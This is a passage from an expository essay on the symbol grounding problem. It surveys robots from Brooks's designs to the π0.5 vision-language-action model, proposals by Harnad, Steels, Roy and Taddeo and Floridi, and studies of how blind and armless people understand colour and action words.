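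The puzzle shows that symbols and planning are different things, though critics of symbolic AI had often treated them as one. The claim about Brooks's robots is less impressive because it depends on such a wide definition of a symbol. Vera and Simon say that a symbol can be the activation of a neuron and that DNA contains symbols. If so, it is hard to imagine any intelligent creature that isn't a symbol system, yet Newell and Simon had presented their hypothesis as one that evidence could refute. Clancey (1993), in a reply that shares the main title *Situated Action*, calls it a category error to treat brain processes as the same kind of thing as the symbols people create.

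Under Harnad's narrower definition, Brooks is right that Allen had no symbols, because it contained no explicit rules made of tokens and no tokens that it could recombine. But Vera and Simon are right that its signals designate something, at least in Newell and Simon's sense. Brooks says that the meaning of a message depends on how the designer made the sender and receiver behave. This is close to Millikan's view that a signal's content depends on the system that uses it. It also means that the designer supplied much of the content. Mariarosaria Taddeo and Luciano Floridi later concluded that every grounding scheme they reviewed relied on such help.

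Vera and Simon's better evidence against Brooks was that robots without plans couldn't do some tasks. Chuck Thorpe's group at Carnegie Mellon had built indoor robots that worked much like Brooks's, and they failed badly outdoors. The group then built Navlab, a self-driving van. In one version, a neural network learned to keep the van on the road from examples of a person driving. It steered well, but it couldn't determine when to turn left to reach a destination. A separate symbolic program with a map took control at those points.

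Brooks thought that adding a symbolic planner to a reactive robot only postponed the planner's problems. He believed that his own approach could eventually explain all of human intelligence. *The Engineering of Physical Grounding* (Brooks, 1993) proposed to test this with an almost human-like head and an arm. Brooks asked whether patterns of sensing and movement could be built up into abstractions, and whether the machinery for handling objects could be reused for making symbols. He regarded these as engineering questions, to be answered by building the system and seeing how far it got.

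### Robots trained on images, text and action

The most familiar descendant of Brooks's robots is the Roomba vacuum cleaner, which iRobot, a company he co-founded, began selling in 2002. Early models had no map and cleaned by moving in spirals, following walls and changing direction when they bumped into things. This worked, but they could cover some patches several times and miss others. In 2015 iRobot introduced a model that used a camera to build a map and track where it had been. As with Toto, a map was useful once the task depended on places the robot couldn't currently sense.

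A different kind of robot, controlled by a *vision-language-action model*, has since become common in research. The model is a neural network that takes in camera images and a written instruction and produces movements. Its designers usually start with a network already trained on images and text from the web, then train it further on recordings of robots at work.

In 2025 the company Physical Intelligence described one of these in a paper called *π0.5*. The system controlled two-armed robots on wheeled bases. Its training data included about 400 hours of such robots doing household tasks in roughly 100 homes. But in the first phase of training, 97.6% of the examples came from elsewhere, including other kinds of robots and the web. The researchers then tested the system in three real homes that weren't in the training data. It could clean a kitchen or bedroom there by putting dishes in the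 sink or clothes in a laundry basket, in tasks that took 10 to 15 minutes.

They also varied the number of homes in the training data from 3 to 104, and performance in unfamiliar homes generally improved as the number rose. With 104, the system did about as well as a version trained in the test homes. It still made mistakes relevant to Kirsh's argument, such as sometimes opening and closing a drawer repeatedly while putting things away. Its own arm could also hide the spill it was meant to wipe up.

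In a September 2025 essay, *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, Brooks criticised companies that hope to teach humanoid robots to use their hands mainly by showing them videos of people. A human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors, and video doesn't record their signals. He describes an experiment in which a person with numbed fingertips took about four times as long as usual to pick up a match and light it. He argues that neural networks learned to recognise speech and images only after engineers had found good ways to record sound and light, and that there is no comparable tradition for touch.

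This argument applies the physical grounding hypothesis to video instead of typed input. It gives good reason to doubt that robots can learn to use their hands skilfully from videos alone. It counts less against *π0.5*, whose robots had simple grippers instead of fingers and learned partly from recordings of their own movements. Those robots did useful work without a sense of touch, though nothing as delicate as lighting a match.

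Brooks can take some credit for these systems. Nobody gave *π0.5* a list of the objects in a kitchen or rules about cups. It didn't build an explicit model of the room and plan inside it, as the Stanford Cart had done. It kept taking new camera images and produced about a second of movement at a time. In other ways it does the opposite of what he recommended, using a single large network instead of independent layers, and general vision instead of vision designed for one task. Kirsh doubted that a robot with special detectors for soda cans could learn to pick up coffee cups, and said that it would need representations that capture what cans and cups have in common. The success of general training in unfamiliar homes supports Kirsh on this.

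The system also used words. Given an instruction such as "clean the bedroom", it first produced a short text naming the next step, such as picking up a pillow, and then the movements for that step. Navlab had needed a separate symbolic program to decide what to do next, whereas here one network both chose the step and produced the movements. The text is made of tokens that recombine, which seems to support Simon, but the rules for producing it are not written down as symbols anywhere.

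The researchers tested how much this text mattered by removing it. One version learned to name the next step during training, but when it ran, it went straight from the instruction to the movements. It performed better than versions that had never learned to name the steps, and only the full system did better. The words therefore seem to have helped mostly by shaping what the network learned, and the robot could do much of the task without producing them. This supports Brooks about what a robot needs while it is acting, but not about what it needs in order to learn.

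Neither version had much memory. The researchers say more memory could help with tasks such as moving between rooms or remembering where things are kept, which a robot can't do just by looking at what is in front of it.

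## Can a system ground its own symbols through perception and action?

People chose *π0.5*'s training data and wrote its instructions, though nobody gave it a definition of a cup. If its words are about anything, that may be only because those people already knew what the words meant. Several researchers have tried to avoid this dependence by designing machines whose symbols would get their meaning from the machines' own perception and action. One influential design comes from the same 1990 paper as the Chinese–Chinese dictionary example.

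### Harnad's striped horse

Harnad starts from two human abilities. People can *discriminate* things, by judging whether two of them look the same and how different they are. They can also *identify* a thing by giving it a name. Someone who has never heard of tapirs can tell two tapirs apart without being able to identify either. Harnad's model explains both abilities and then adds language:

1. The system forms an *iconic representation* of what it senses, such as a copy of the shape that a horse casts on the retina. It discriminates two things by superimposing their icons and measuring the mismatch.
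2. It filters the icons and keeps only the features that distinguish members of a category from things it might confuse with them. The result is a *categorical representation*. Some of the detectors that do this filtering may be innate, but the system has to learn most of them.
3. It attaches a name, such as "horse", to the output of each detector.
4. It combines these names to describe new categories, such as "zebra" = "horse" & "stripes".

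Icons alone aren't enough to identify horses because horses cast too many shapes, which blend into those of mules and donkeys. Harnad suggests that a neural network could learn the detectors. It would receive icons and feedback about their names, and adjust its connections until it named them correctly.

On Harnad's view, icons and detectors have no meaning by themselves, and neither does a camera's image. At first the name "horse" has none either, because it is only a response that reliably occurs near horses, like the parrot's "red". It becomes a symbol when the system can combine it with other names into statements about what belongs to which category. "Zebra" then inherits its grounding from "horse" and "stripes", so someone who could recognise horses and stripes could recognise a zebra the first time they saw one. In the same way, a household robot with tests for pots, lids and spouts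 might find a teapot without a teapot test.

The detectors give this system some protection against Putnam's permutations, as the robot's camera did, because cherries don't trigger the horse detector. But they don't solve the disjunction problem. Harnad requires a detector only to resolve the confusions the system has met so far, so a horse detector trained where there are no donkeys might respond to donkeys too, and the model doesn't explain why that would be a mistake.

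The zebra formula also applies to things that aren't zebras. A horse behind a striped fence triggers both detectors, so the system needs to represent that the stripes are *on* the horse. Even then, a horse with painted stripes would count as a zebra. The formula describes what zebras look like, which is enough to recognise most of them but not to say what a zebra is.

In *The Hearts of Symbols*, Touretzky (1993) argues that the senses could directly ground "red" or "striped" but not "horse". He thinks recognising a horse takes innate knowledge of three-dimensional space, surfaces and body parts, along with expectations about the scene. If so, Harnad's detector would contain much of the intelligence that needs explaining. Neural networks have since learned to recognise horses in photographs without anyone programming a theory of space into them, so Touretzky probably overestimated how much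 has to be innate. But the early successes needed huge numbers of photographs that people had labelled.

Touretzky's other objection concerns how people use words metaphorically. In conversation, he says, "heart" almost always refers to feelings or to the most important part of something. A detector for organs with atria and ventricles doesn't explain how an argument can have a heart. We could define the heart of an argument as the part that is central or vital to it, but "central" and "vital" are also metaphors here. Harnad's "&" doesn't explain metaphors, but that is more a gap in his theory of language than a reason to think "heart" is ungrounded.

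### How many words need their own detector?

If "zebra" can inherit its grounding, many other words probably can too. *The Latent Structure of Dictionaries* (Vincent-Lamarre, Blondin Massé, Harnad and colleagues, 2014) works out how many words a learner must already know to learn the rest of a dictionary from its definitions.

As in Blondin-Massé's 2008 study, they treat a dictionary as a *directed graph*, with an arrow to each word from every content word in its definition. A miniature dictionary might look like this:

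| Word | Definition | Arrows come from |
|---|---|---|
| dark | not light | light |
| light | not dark | dark |
| band | a stripe | stripe |
| stripe | a dark band | dark, band |
| horse | a steed | steed |
| steed | a horse | horse |
| zebra | a horse with stripes | horse, stripe |

Someone who knows none of these words can't learn any of them from their definitions. Someone who knows "dark", "band" and "horse" can look up "light", "stripe" and "steed", and then "zebra". "Dark", "band" and "horse" are therefore a grounding set.

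A grounding set has to include at least one word from every loop of definitions, because a learner who knows none of the words in a loop can't learn any of them from definitions. The miniature dictionary has three separate loops: dark–light, band–stripe and horse–steed. The smallest grounding sets therefore have three words, one from each loop, and there are eight (2³) such sets.

Finding a smallest set is much harder in a real dictionary, where the loops overlap. The researchers first removed every word that no definition uses, such as "zebra", and repeated this until there were no such words left. The remaining words form the *kernel*, which is enough to define everything else. They then searched the kernel for a minimal grounding set:

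| Dictionary | Words | Kernel | Minimal grounding set | Share of all words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge | 25,132 | 2,241 | 373 | 1.5% |
| Longman | 31,026 | 2,326 | 452 | 1.5% |
| WordNet | 85,195 | 9,802 | 1,094 | 1.3% |
| Merriam-Webster | 91,388 | 10,955 | 1,396 | 1.5% |

The sets for WordNet and Merriam-Webster are only close to minimal, even after several days of computing. Every dictionary also has a vast number of minimal sets, so there is no single list of 373 words that everyone must learn first.

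Only some of the words in these sets name things you can point at. About three-quarters of the kernel is a *core*, in which a chain of definitions leads from almost any word to any other. People learn the core words younger and use them more often than the rest of the dictionary, but the core words are no more concrete on average. The core words in minimal sets are even less concrete than other core words. The sets also include words from the rest of the kernel, and these tend to be concrete.

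The study therefore gives a minimum number of words a learner must learn from something other than definitions. It doesn't show that the senses supply them. The minimum also applies only to a simplified dictionary, because the researchers ignored words such as "not" and "with" and treated each definition as an unordered list. In the miniature dictionary, knowing "light" helps you learn "dark" only if you understand "not", and "a horse with stripes" produces the same arrows as "a stripe with horses".

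They also used only the first meaning listed for each word as a given part of speech. *Approaching the Source of Symbol Grounding with Confluent Reductions of Abstract Meaning* (2025), a later attempt to go beyond this restriction, raises the question of how an algorithm could identify which meaning of a word is used in a definition.

### Robots that invent their own words

Even a learner with detectors for all 373 words would normally have got the words from other people. In *The symbol grounding problem has been solved, so what's next?*, Steels (2008) thinks that a machine has to ground its symbols without this help. In the early 1970s, the robot Shakey could obey an instruction to go to the next room and approach a big pyramid, but its programmers had decided how it should apply "big" and "pyramid". Steels doesn't think training on labelled examples solves the problem either, because a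 person still chooses the examples and supplies the words.

His own robots start without any words or colour categories and develop both by playing a guessing game. One round goes like this:

1. Two robots walk up to a table with coloured samples on it. One of them, at random, becomes the speaker, and the other is the hearer.
2. The speaker picks a sample as the topic. Suppose it is red.
3. The speaker looks for a category that covers the topic and none of the other samples. Each category is a region around a typical colour, or *prototype*. If no category singles out the topic, the speaker adds a new prototype.
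4. The speaker says its word for the category. If it doesn't have one, it makes one up from random syllables, such as "wabado".
5. The hearer finds the category that it associates with the word and points to the sample that fits. If the word is new to it, the round fails, and the hearer uses the feedback to guess what the word means.
6. If the hearer pointed to the topic, the robots strengthen the link between the word and the category and weaken competing links. If it pointed to something else, they weaken the link they used. They also adjust the scores of the categories themselves.

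Agents use a word more often after it works, which strengthens it further, so the group gradually settles on one vocabulary. Steels reports an experiment with 20 agents (several agents can take turns using the same robot body). By the end, they succeeded in almost every round, and their colour categories had become similar, though not identical. When agents only had to tell colours apart, without naming them, their categories varied much more, so talking about colours affected how the agents divided them up.

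Steels concludes that this is a solution to the symbol grounding problem, "if there is ever going to be one". His evidence is that the agents would succeed only by chance if they failed to coordinate their words and categories.

In the game, unlike in Harnad's model, the practice of the group does give each robot a standard outside its own detector. If a robot says "wabado" for green when the others use it for red, they will point to the wrong sample. Other speakers provide a similar standard in Brandom's theory.

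But a group can play perfectly without settling what its words mean. Suppose one robot's category for "wabado" covers only red, and another's covers red and orange. They will agree in every round until one includes an orange sample. Until then, as in the "gavagai" case, their success is equally good evidence for either meaning.

The robots also had more help than Steels's description of the result suggests. He says that human designers did not supply their symbols or meanings, but people wrote the rules of the game, gave the robots a way to measure colour, and programmed them to respond to pointing. In the discussion printed after his paper, he accepts that basic mechanisms such as associative memory have to be innate.

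In *Which symbol grounding problem should we try to solve?*, Müller asks whose success the robots are achieving. The programmers set the standard of success, and a robot loses nothing it needs when its partner points to the wrong square. This is a good reason to doubt that the game matters to the robots, but a weaker reason to doubt that "wabado" is about a colour, since people can refer to the pieces in games whose rules somebody else invented.

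### A cup as a set of predictions

A robot that can name colours may know very little about the objects that have them. In *Semiotic Schemas*, Roy (2005) gives an account of what it takes to have a belief about an object, based on talking robots that his group built at MIT. He says a robot has a grounded belief that a particular cup is on the table only if the cup caused the belief, for example by reflecting light into a camera, and the belief supports predictions about the cup that depend on what the robot does.

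Roy thinks Harnad's account includes only the first condition. If perception only produces an inner picture of a cup, something has to interpret the picture, and that interpreter would need an interpreter of its own. A prediction doesn't need an interpreter, because the robot can compare it with what its sensors register next.

Roy's main example is Ripley, a robot arm with seven joints that works above a round table. It has two cameras and touch sensors on its gripper. In Roy's framework, a belief that there is a cup at a location L is a *schema*, a network of linked actions and expected results:

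- Looking at L should reveal a region with the shape of a cup.
- Reaching to L should bring the gripper into contact with something.
- Closing the gripper there should produce a stable grip.
- Moving the gripper after that should move the cup to a new location.

The robot uses the same location to guide its cameras and its arm, which links what it sees and what it touches to one object. A photograph lying on the table gets a similar schema, except that reaching for it should fail, because the gripper can't feel anything so flat. Words for properties work in the same way. To ground "soft" and "hard", the robot closes its gripper on an object and measures the resistance.

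This lets the robot discover some of its own mistakes, which the camera that misclassified a cow as a horse at dusk could not do. For example, a circular patch in the robot's camera image might come from a ball, a disc or a can seen from above. The robot can set up a schema for each possibility and then lean over to look from the side, where the three schemas make different predictions.

Roy's schemas combine the two halves of meaning that Dummett described, since they include both what leads the robot to apply "cup" and what should follow from applying it. But a robot can't correct an error that its predictions don't reveal. A pencil pot with a handle looks like a cup, and the gripper can lift it like one. Roy admits that the schema leaves out a cup's main function, holding things. Adding a prediction that coffee will stay inside would let the robot detect a cup with a hole, but the pencil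 pot would pass that test too.

A failed prediction can also have two explanations. If coffee runs out of the bottom, either the thing isn't a cup or the schema is wrong about cups. This was the problem with the drilled cups in the first section, and testing doesn't remove it, because the robot still has to decide which part of its model to change.

Roy holds that a belief has no value to an agent unless it could affect the agent's predictions about its own actions, which brings his account close to verificationism. Suppose a robot has a record of a cup that stood on the table last year and has since been smashed and thrown away. The record may make no difference to anything the robot can now do, but it is still either true or false. Roy doesn't require every belief to be directly grounded, however. A robot can also learn about a cup from someone else, as long as some of its beliefs come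 from its own contact with the world.

People designed the structure of Ripley's schemas, and Roy sees no problem with this. His conditions concern how the robot forms and checks its beliefs, regardless of whether its means of doing so came from an engineer, evolution or its own discoveries.

### Taddeo and Floridi's condition

Mariarosaria Taddeo and Luciano Floridi have a much stricter standard. Taddeo and Floridi, in *Solving the Symbol Grounding Problem* (2005), reviewed eight proposals against what they call the *zero semantical commitment condition*. It has two prohibitions:

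- A solution can't assume that the machine has any meanings, or other semantic resources, built in.
- It can't let anyone who already has such resources supply them from outside.

The machine may have sensors, learning algorithms and any other resources, as long as none of them are semantic. Three of the eight proposals ground symbols in the machine's representations, as Harnad's does. Another three try to get such representations from the behaviour of robots somewhat like Brooks's, and the last two try to ground symbols without representations. Taddeo and Floridi conclude that all eight fail the condition, though they accept that some of the designs may work well in practice.

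Taddeo and Floridi test Harnad's model by imagining a robot called PERC, which has a camera and a neural network and must form a category such as "quadruped animal". If people train the network on examples with the correct answers, they are supplying the meaning. If the network looks for patterns without being given answers, it still needs built-in biases that favour some patterns. Otherwise it might group the horses it sees by their whiteness instead of their four legs. Taddeo and Floridi add that a person has to check whether the resulting groups make sense.

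The point about biases is strong, because any collection of pictures can be sorted in countless ways. The point about checking is weaker. If PERC has sorted the animals by their legs, it has done so whether or not anybody looks at the result.

### Would an infant meet the condition?

Newborns follow a face-like pattern with their eyes further than a scrambled one. As they grow, adults who already know the language name things for them and correct their mistakes. If the preference for faces is a built-in meaning and the teaching supplies meaning from outside, then infants violate both of the condition's prohibitions. But people mean things by their words, so the condition would then be useless as a test of whether a system's symbols have meaning.

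Taddeo and Floridi could reply that neither kind of help is semantic. Perhaps the preference is just a response to two dark patches above a third, and the word "cup" is just a sound that adults make near cups. They do allow a machine "educational" resources. But by the same reasoning, a labelled photograph is just a pattern with a label, and Harnad's network could use it without breaking the condition.

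Another reply is that evolution, unlike an engineer, has no meanings to pass on. This reply would allow for the infant's biases but not for its teachers. It would also imply that an exact copy of the infant's visual system fails the condition if an engineer built it. Supporters of teleosemantics might accept that, since they already say something similar about Swampman, but others will find it arbitrary.

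Horst's two readings of "derived" help explain what has gone wrong. A child's meanings are derived in the causal sense, because they come partly from other people's. The vending machine's meanings are derived in the other sense, since they change when the machine gets new users in Panama. A child's word "cup" keeps its meaning even if the child's parents move away. So outside help in *acquiring* a meaning needn't make the meaning depend on outside interpreters.

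The condition is more reasonable as a rule about explanations. A theory of how meaning began can't assume that somebody already had it. Children learn from people who were themselves taught, but at some point our ancestors must have had symbols without anyone to teach them. Müller agrees that one real question is how a species could develop meaningful symbols, but he thinks the condition excludes evolutionary answers, the obvious kind, because evolution works by changing what animals are born with.

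### A robot with states for dark and light

Two years later the same authors, Taddeo and Floridi, offered a solution that they believed met the condition. *A Praxical Solution of the Symbol Grounding Problem* (2007) presents an *action-based semantics*, in which a symbol's first meaning is an internal state that the robot enters when it acts.

Taddeo and Floridi's imaginary robot, FOTOC, drives around a laboratory with a light sensor on each side. It consists of two connected machines. The first interacts with the surroundings, entering one state in dark places and another in light places. The second monitors the first and attaches a symbol to each of its states. Turning left also produces its own state, which can get a symbol in the same way. It doesn't matter why the robot turned left, or whether it was supposed to. They argue that this stage involves no semantic resources, because the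 state is a mechanical result of what the robot does.

They then describe how a population of such robots could come to share symbols through learning and artificial evolution. In FOTOC, meanings come before communication. This reverses the order in Wittgenstein's account of language as a social game, in which a builder's word "slab" gets its meaning from its use with a co-worker.

Critics have objected that these symbols can't misrepresent anything. Suppose someone puts tape over FOTOC's light sensors in a sunny room. The first machine enters its dark state, and the second produces the symbol for that state. If the symbol means that state, the robot has made no mistake. The symbol could be wrong about the room only if it represented the room, and the theory hasn't yet explained how it could. Critics also say the theory doesn't specify what the symbols are for, so it is unclear why the robot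 would need them.

In *A formal framework for the symbol grounding problem*, Johnston and Williams warn that we could "solve" the problem trivially by letting a symbol stand for whatever situations "stimulate the generation of the symbol". Any symbol with a cause would then have a meaning. FOTOC's symbols don't get their meaning quite this easily, because they stand for internal states and not for all the causes of those states, but it is just as hard to get their meaning wrong.

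It is also doubtful that the proposal meets Taddeo and Floridi's own condition. FOTOC treats all dark places alike because someone chose to give it coarse sensors. They would say that this is a fact about hardware, not meaning. That is fair, but Harnad could say the same about a neural network's built-in biases.

Müller raises a different objection, about whether FOTOC has goals. Taddeo and Floridi had rejected some rival systems for having a built-in standard of success. If FOTOC has no goals, nothing counts as success for it, and it is hard to see what makes its states more meaningful than those of a sunflower turning towards the sun. If it does have goals, it fails the condition they used to reject the other systems.

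Taddeo and Floridi mention sunflowers as an example of goal-directed behaviour that evolved without any semantic resources. This suggests a way out of Müller's dilemma, because FOTOC could have goals of that kind. Its symbols might then be right or wrong depending on whether they helped it achieve those goals, as in teleosemantics. But Taddeo and Floridi say that purposes play no part in the first stage of their theory. Also, if evolved goals are acceptable, it is hard to object to evolved detectors.

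### Müller's separate problems

Part of the disagreement is about what a solution would have to explain. Müller lists five problems that people have called symbol grounding:

1. If thinking is computation over symbols, the symbols need a grounding before any thinking can start.
2. We want a system that produces meaningful symbols but has no goals, whether innate or external.
3. We want to find settings that make a machine link words to types of object in the right way.
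4. We want to understand how some species came to have meaningful symbols.
5. We want to build a system with meaning from a computer, sensors and motors.

Müller thinks only the last two have solutions, and that scientists rather than philosophers will find them. Taddeo and Floridi are working on something like the second, while Steels mostly addresses the third with his robots. So Steels's claim to have solved the problem and Taddeo and Floridi's claim that it remained open were partly about different problems.

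Müller also adapts Chalmers's distinction between the easy and hard problems of consciousness. The easy problem of symbol grounding is to explain and reproduce what meaning enables people to do. The hard problem is to explain how a physical system can have meaning at all, which for Müller includes the conscious experience of understanding. He recommends working on the easy problem.

Harnad's standard is close to this recommendation. He says that if a machine meets his eight conditions for a symbol system and can discriminate, identify and describe everything its symbols refer to, that ability fixes what the symbols mean. He accepts that this wouldn't guarantee subjective meaning, but he thinks it is as close as we can get if the machine's abilities match a person's.

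Dividing the problem into behaviour and experience leaves out reference. We could know how each of Steels's robots will respond to its first orange sample, and be sure that none of them is conscious, without knowing whether "wabado" correctly applies to that sample. If the robots disagree, they will adjust their categories until they agree, but their agreement doesn't settle which of them was using the word correctly before.

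## Do people need to perceive a thing to know what its word means?

Harnad, Steels and Roy all tied at least some of a robot's words to its own sensors. If people's words depend on their senses in the same way, someone born blind shouldn't understand "red", and someone born without hands might have trouble with "clap". Psychologists have tested both predictions.

### Barsalou's perceptual symbols

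In *Perceptual Symbol Systems* (1999), the psychologist Lawrence Barsalou proposed that concepts reuse the brain states involved in perception. When you pick up a cup, neurons respond to its shape, colour and weight. According to Barsalou, you then form a concept of cups like this:

1. Attention selects part of that activity, such as the response to the handle, and other brain areas store a record of it.
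2. Records from many cups accumulate and become linked.
3. When you later think about cups, these records partly re-create the activity that a real cup would cause.

Barsalou calls this re-creation a *simulation*, which may be incomplete or unconscious. In Harnad's model, the name "horse" is an arbitrary token attached to a detector, whereas in Barsalou's the concept itself consists of perceptual states, so replacing it with a token like G17 would change the rest of the mind.

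Brain imaging gives this view some support. *Object knowledge representation in the human visual cortex* explains that remembering that roses are red activates areas on the underside of the brain that also respond to colours people see. But this activity could be a side effect, just as the thought of a lemon can make your mouth water even though you don't need saliva to understand "lemon". *Memory and Representation of Vision-Related Verbs in Early Blind Individuals* distinguishes three possibilities: simulation might be necessary for knowledge, helpful but not necessary, or neither. Studying people who have never had a particular sense can show whether that sense is necessary.

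### Hippos with fur

Blind children understand colour words better than John Locke supposed. He thought a blind person who heard that marigolds are yellow might take "yellow" to describe their texture. Kelli, a blind four-year-old whom Barbara Landau and Lila Gleitman studied in the 1980s, knew that colours belong to physical things and that only eyes can detect them.

Marina Bedny's group at Johns Hopkins University has tested such knowledge in much more detail. In *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults*, Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019) compared 20 people blind from birth with two groups of sighted people, 20 in the laboratory and 35 online. Fifteen of the 20 blind participants judged elephants bigger than rhinos, as did 19 of the 20 sighted people in the laboratory. But only the sighted participants consistently judged bears bigger than cows.

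In the main task, participants sorted 30 animals into piles by shape, then by skin texture, then by colour. For every pair of animals, the researchers calculated how often each group put the two in the same pile. They then correlated the two groups' results, so that 1 would mean the groups ranked the pairs in exactly the same order. They also measured how easy each feature was to describe, using an index that is higher when sighted people label their piles with the same few words:

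| Feature | Agreement between blind and sighted groups | Ease of description |
|---|---|---|
| Shape | 0.81 | 0.11 |
| Skin texture | 0.77 | 0.17 |
| Colour | 0.35 | 0.47 |

Blind and sighted participants agreed least about the animals' colour. Sighted participants put polar bears, sheep and swans in a white pile, and pigs and flamingos in a pink one, but the blind group's sorting showed no such colour groups. This suggests that blind people don't learn what animals look like mainly by remembering descriptions, because then they should have agreed with the sighted most about colour.

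Kim and her co-authors think that blind people infer an animal's appearance from the kind of animal it is. Half of the blind participants said that hippos have fur, which is a sensible guess about a land mammal. When asked which of a parrot, an ostrich and a giraffe has the most different shape, 65% of sighted participants chose the parrot, while 63% of blind participants chose the giraffe, the only one that isn't a bird. Inference sometimes gave more accurate answers than sight. Blind participants were more likely than sighted ones to say that sharks have scales (55% against 20%), which they do, though the scales are too fine to see easily.

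One weakness in the case against learning from descriptions is that people may rarely mention a colour even if it is easy to describe. Kim and her co-authors knew of no evidence that people talk less about animals' colours than about their shapes. But Hauptman, Keil and colleagues (2025), in *Learning visual appearance from language is mediated by causal intuitive theories*, cite later work in which uncommon colours, such as green for bananas, appear in text more often than common ones. Someone who learned about bananas from what people say could easily get their usual colour wrong.

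Neither explanation implies that blind people don't understand "white". Someone who doesn't know that swans are white is missing a fact about swans. A sighted person can know what "black" means without knowing what colour a tapir is.

### Why two stop signs match

Asking people to reason with colour words is a better test of whether they understand them. Kim, Aheimer and colleagues (2021) gave such a test to 20 blind and 19 sighted people in *Shared understanding of color among sighted and blind adults*. Barratt (2021) describes the test's three parts in *Blind and sighted people understand colour similarly*.

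In the first part, blind and sighted participants gave the usual colours of 54 kinds of object. Only half of the blind participants said bananas are yellow, while nearly all of the sighted did. But when asked whether two objects of the same kind would have the same colour, both groups made the same distinctions. For example, they expected two strawberries or two stop signs to match, but were less confident about two books.

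In the second part, participants imagined finding an unknown civilisation on an island, with objects such as green gems that supplied power and yellow devices for spraying chemicals in the home. They estimated how likely the next object of each kind was to be the same colour as the first. Blind and sighted people again gave similar answers, although none of them could have seen these objects or heard about them before.

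Finally, participants explained why things have their colours. For natural things, about a third of the explanations in both groups were just that the things are that way, and a similar share described a process, such as photosynthesis making plants green. For objects like stop signs, about half of each group mentioned convention and about a quarter mentioned visibility.

Hauptman and her co-authors asked 19 blind and 59 sighted people how many colours various manufactured objects have. The objects came in 30 pairs of similar shape, such as a fairy-tale book and an instruction manual, or fruit candies and painkillers. Both groups said that the object for which being colourful would be useful had more colours than the other in its pair. One blind participant explained that fairy-tale books are usually for children and that colours grab a child's attention. A sighted participant said that the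 ones at home were colourful.

The blind participants' estimates had an average correlation of 0.59 with those of a separate sighted group, compared with 0.72 for the sighted participants' estimates. But both groups' estimates closely followed other people's ratings of how much having many colours would help the object do its job (0.82 for blind participants and 0.84 for sighted ones).

These studies mostly test an understanding of colour in general. You could predict that two gems will match without knowing how green differs from yellow. But blind adults also know how particular colours are related. In earlier research reviewed by Kim, Elli and Bedny, they judged red and orange to be similar to each other and different from blue and green.

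### Two stores of colour knowledge

If blind and sighted people reach similar answers, they may still store the knowledge differently. In *Two Forms of Knowledge Representations in the Human Brain* (2020), Yanchao Bi's group compared brain activity in sighted people and people blind from birth or early childhood. A region towards the front of the left temporal lobe supported colour knowledge in both groups, while some other regions supported it only in the sighted.

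The researchers concluded that people have at least two stores of knowledge about colour, one from the senses and one from language and reasoning. *Dual coding of knowledge in the human brain* develops this into a general theory. Barsalou would expect sighted people to have the sensory store. But the store from language and reasoning is a problem for him if concepts consist only of re-created perception, particularly because sighted people have it too.

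However, blind people's brains don't simply treat visual words as abstract ones. *Neural representation of visual concepts in people born blind* (Striem-Amit, Wang and colleagues, 2018) compared responses to words such as "red" and "rainbow" with responses to "rain", "cup" and "justice". According to the summary in *Early Production of Imperceptible Words by Infants and Toddlers*, "rainbow" produced a different pattern from both words for things blind people can perceive and abstract words such as "freedom".

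More recent evidence suggests that the two stores aren't fully separate even in people who can see. In 2025, Bi's group reported a study in which 33 stroke patients and 35 people without strokes matched objects to their typical colours (Scimex, *Language shapes how visual knowledge is stored in the brain*). Some of the patients had damage to the connections between language areas and the visual areas that hold colour knowledge. Stronger connections went with clearer colour information in the visual areas and with better performance. This is a correlation, but we wouldn't expect links with language to matter so much if the visual store were just a record of what someone had seen.

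### Handing Art the pen

Barsalou's theory also applies to movement. If understanding "Art handed you the pen" involves simulating a movement towards your body, understanding the sentence might help you make a real movement in that direction.

In 2002, Arthur Glenberg and Michael Kaschak reported the *action-sentence compatibility effect*. People judged whether sentences made sense and answered by moving a hand towards or away from themselves to press a button. In the first experiment, with 35 participants, responses were faster when the movement matched the direction described in the sentence. The effect was 155 milliseconds, nearly 9% of the average response time of 1,766 milliseconds. It became a standard piece of evidence that meaning is grounded in the body.

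Glenberg and Kaschak later helped to organise a much larger test. Morey, Kaschak and colleagues (2021), in *A pre-registered, multi-lab non-replication of the action-sentence compatibility effect (ACE)*, collected data in 18 laboratories and analysed 1,278 participants. They announced in advance that they would treat any effect below 50 milliseconds as negligible. The participants heard each sentence while holding down a button, and if it made sense, they let go and pressed another button nearer to or farther from their body. In the 12 laboratories with native English speakers, the average time before they let go, in milliseconds, was:

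| Sentence | Response towards the body | Response away from the body |
|---|---|---|
| Towards ("Art handed you the pen") | 1,928 | 1,929 |
| Away ("You handed Art the pen") | 1,941 | 1,942 |

If the effect were real, the towards response would be faster in the first row and the away response in the second. Instead, the two rows show the same difference of one millisecond. None of the 18 laboratories found a reliable effect.

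*Embodied Processing at Six Linguistic Granularity Levels* defends embodied theories by arguing that, in almost every laboratory, the participants seem to form two groups, one faster when the directions matched and one slower, whose effects cancel out in the average. It adds that the procedure was complicated, which may have allowed different people to respond in different ways. Sentences may have affected people's movements, but the original theory predicted that matching would help. Unless someone can say in advance whom it will help and whom it will hinder, the theory would be compatible with almost any result.

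Morey and colleagues caution that their result doesn't directly challenge the other experiments and brain imaging that link language with the motor system. But even a reliable effect wouldn't have shown that people *need* the motor system to understand a sentence. In the laboratories that tested native speakers, participants responded correctly about 97% of the time without showing the effect.

### People born without arms

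Gilles Vannuscorps and Alfonso Caramazza tested more directly whether people need motor experience. In 2016 they reported eight experiments with people born with missing or very short arms, who can't covertly imitate a hand movement because they have never been able to make one. *Efficient recognition of facial expressions does not require motor simulation* summarizes this and related work as showing that such people understand hand actions as accurately and as fast as anyone else.

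In a follow-up study, *Effector-specific motor simulation supplements core action recognition processes in adverse conditions*, people born without arms again recognised normal pantomimes of hand actions well. But when they saw the actor only as a few moving points of light, they were worse at recognising arm actions than leg actions. Motor experience therefore seems to help with difficult cases without being necessary for ordinary ones.

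Results are less consistent for judgements about still pictures of hands. *Effect of biomechanical constraints in the hand laterality judgment task* reports on a man born without arms who could tell left hands from right hands in drawings as quickly and accurately as other people. His response times depended on how awkward each position would be for someone with hands, which researchers had usually taken as a sign of motor simulation. But in *Motor control drives visual bodily judgements*, Maimon-Mor, Schone and colleagues (2020) found that people born with one hand made more errors in this kind of task than two-handed people or amputees. The people born with one hand had never seen or moved a second hand of their own, so their errors don't show which kind of experience matters.

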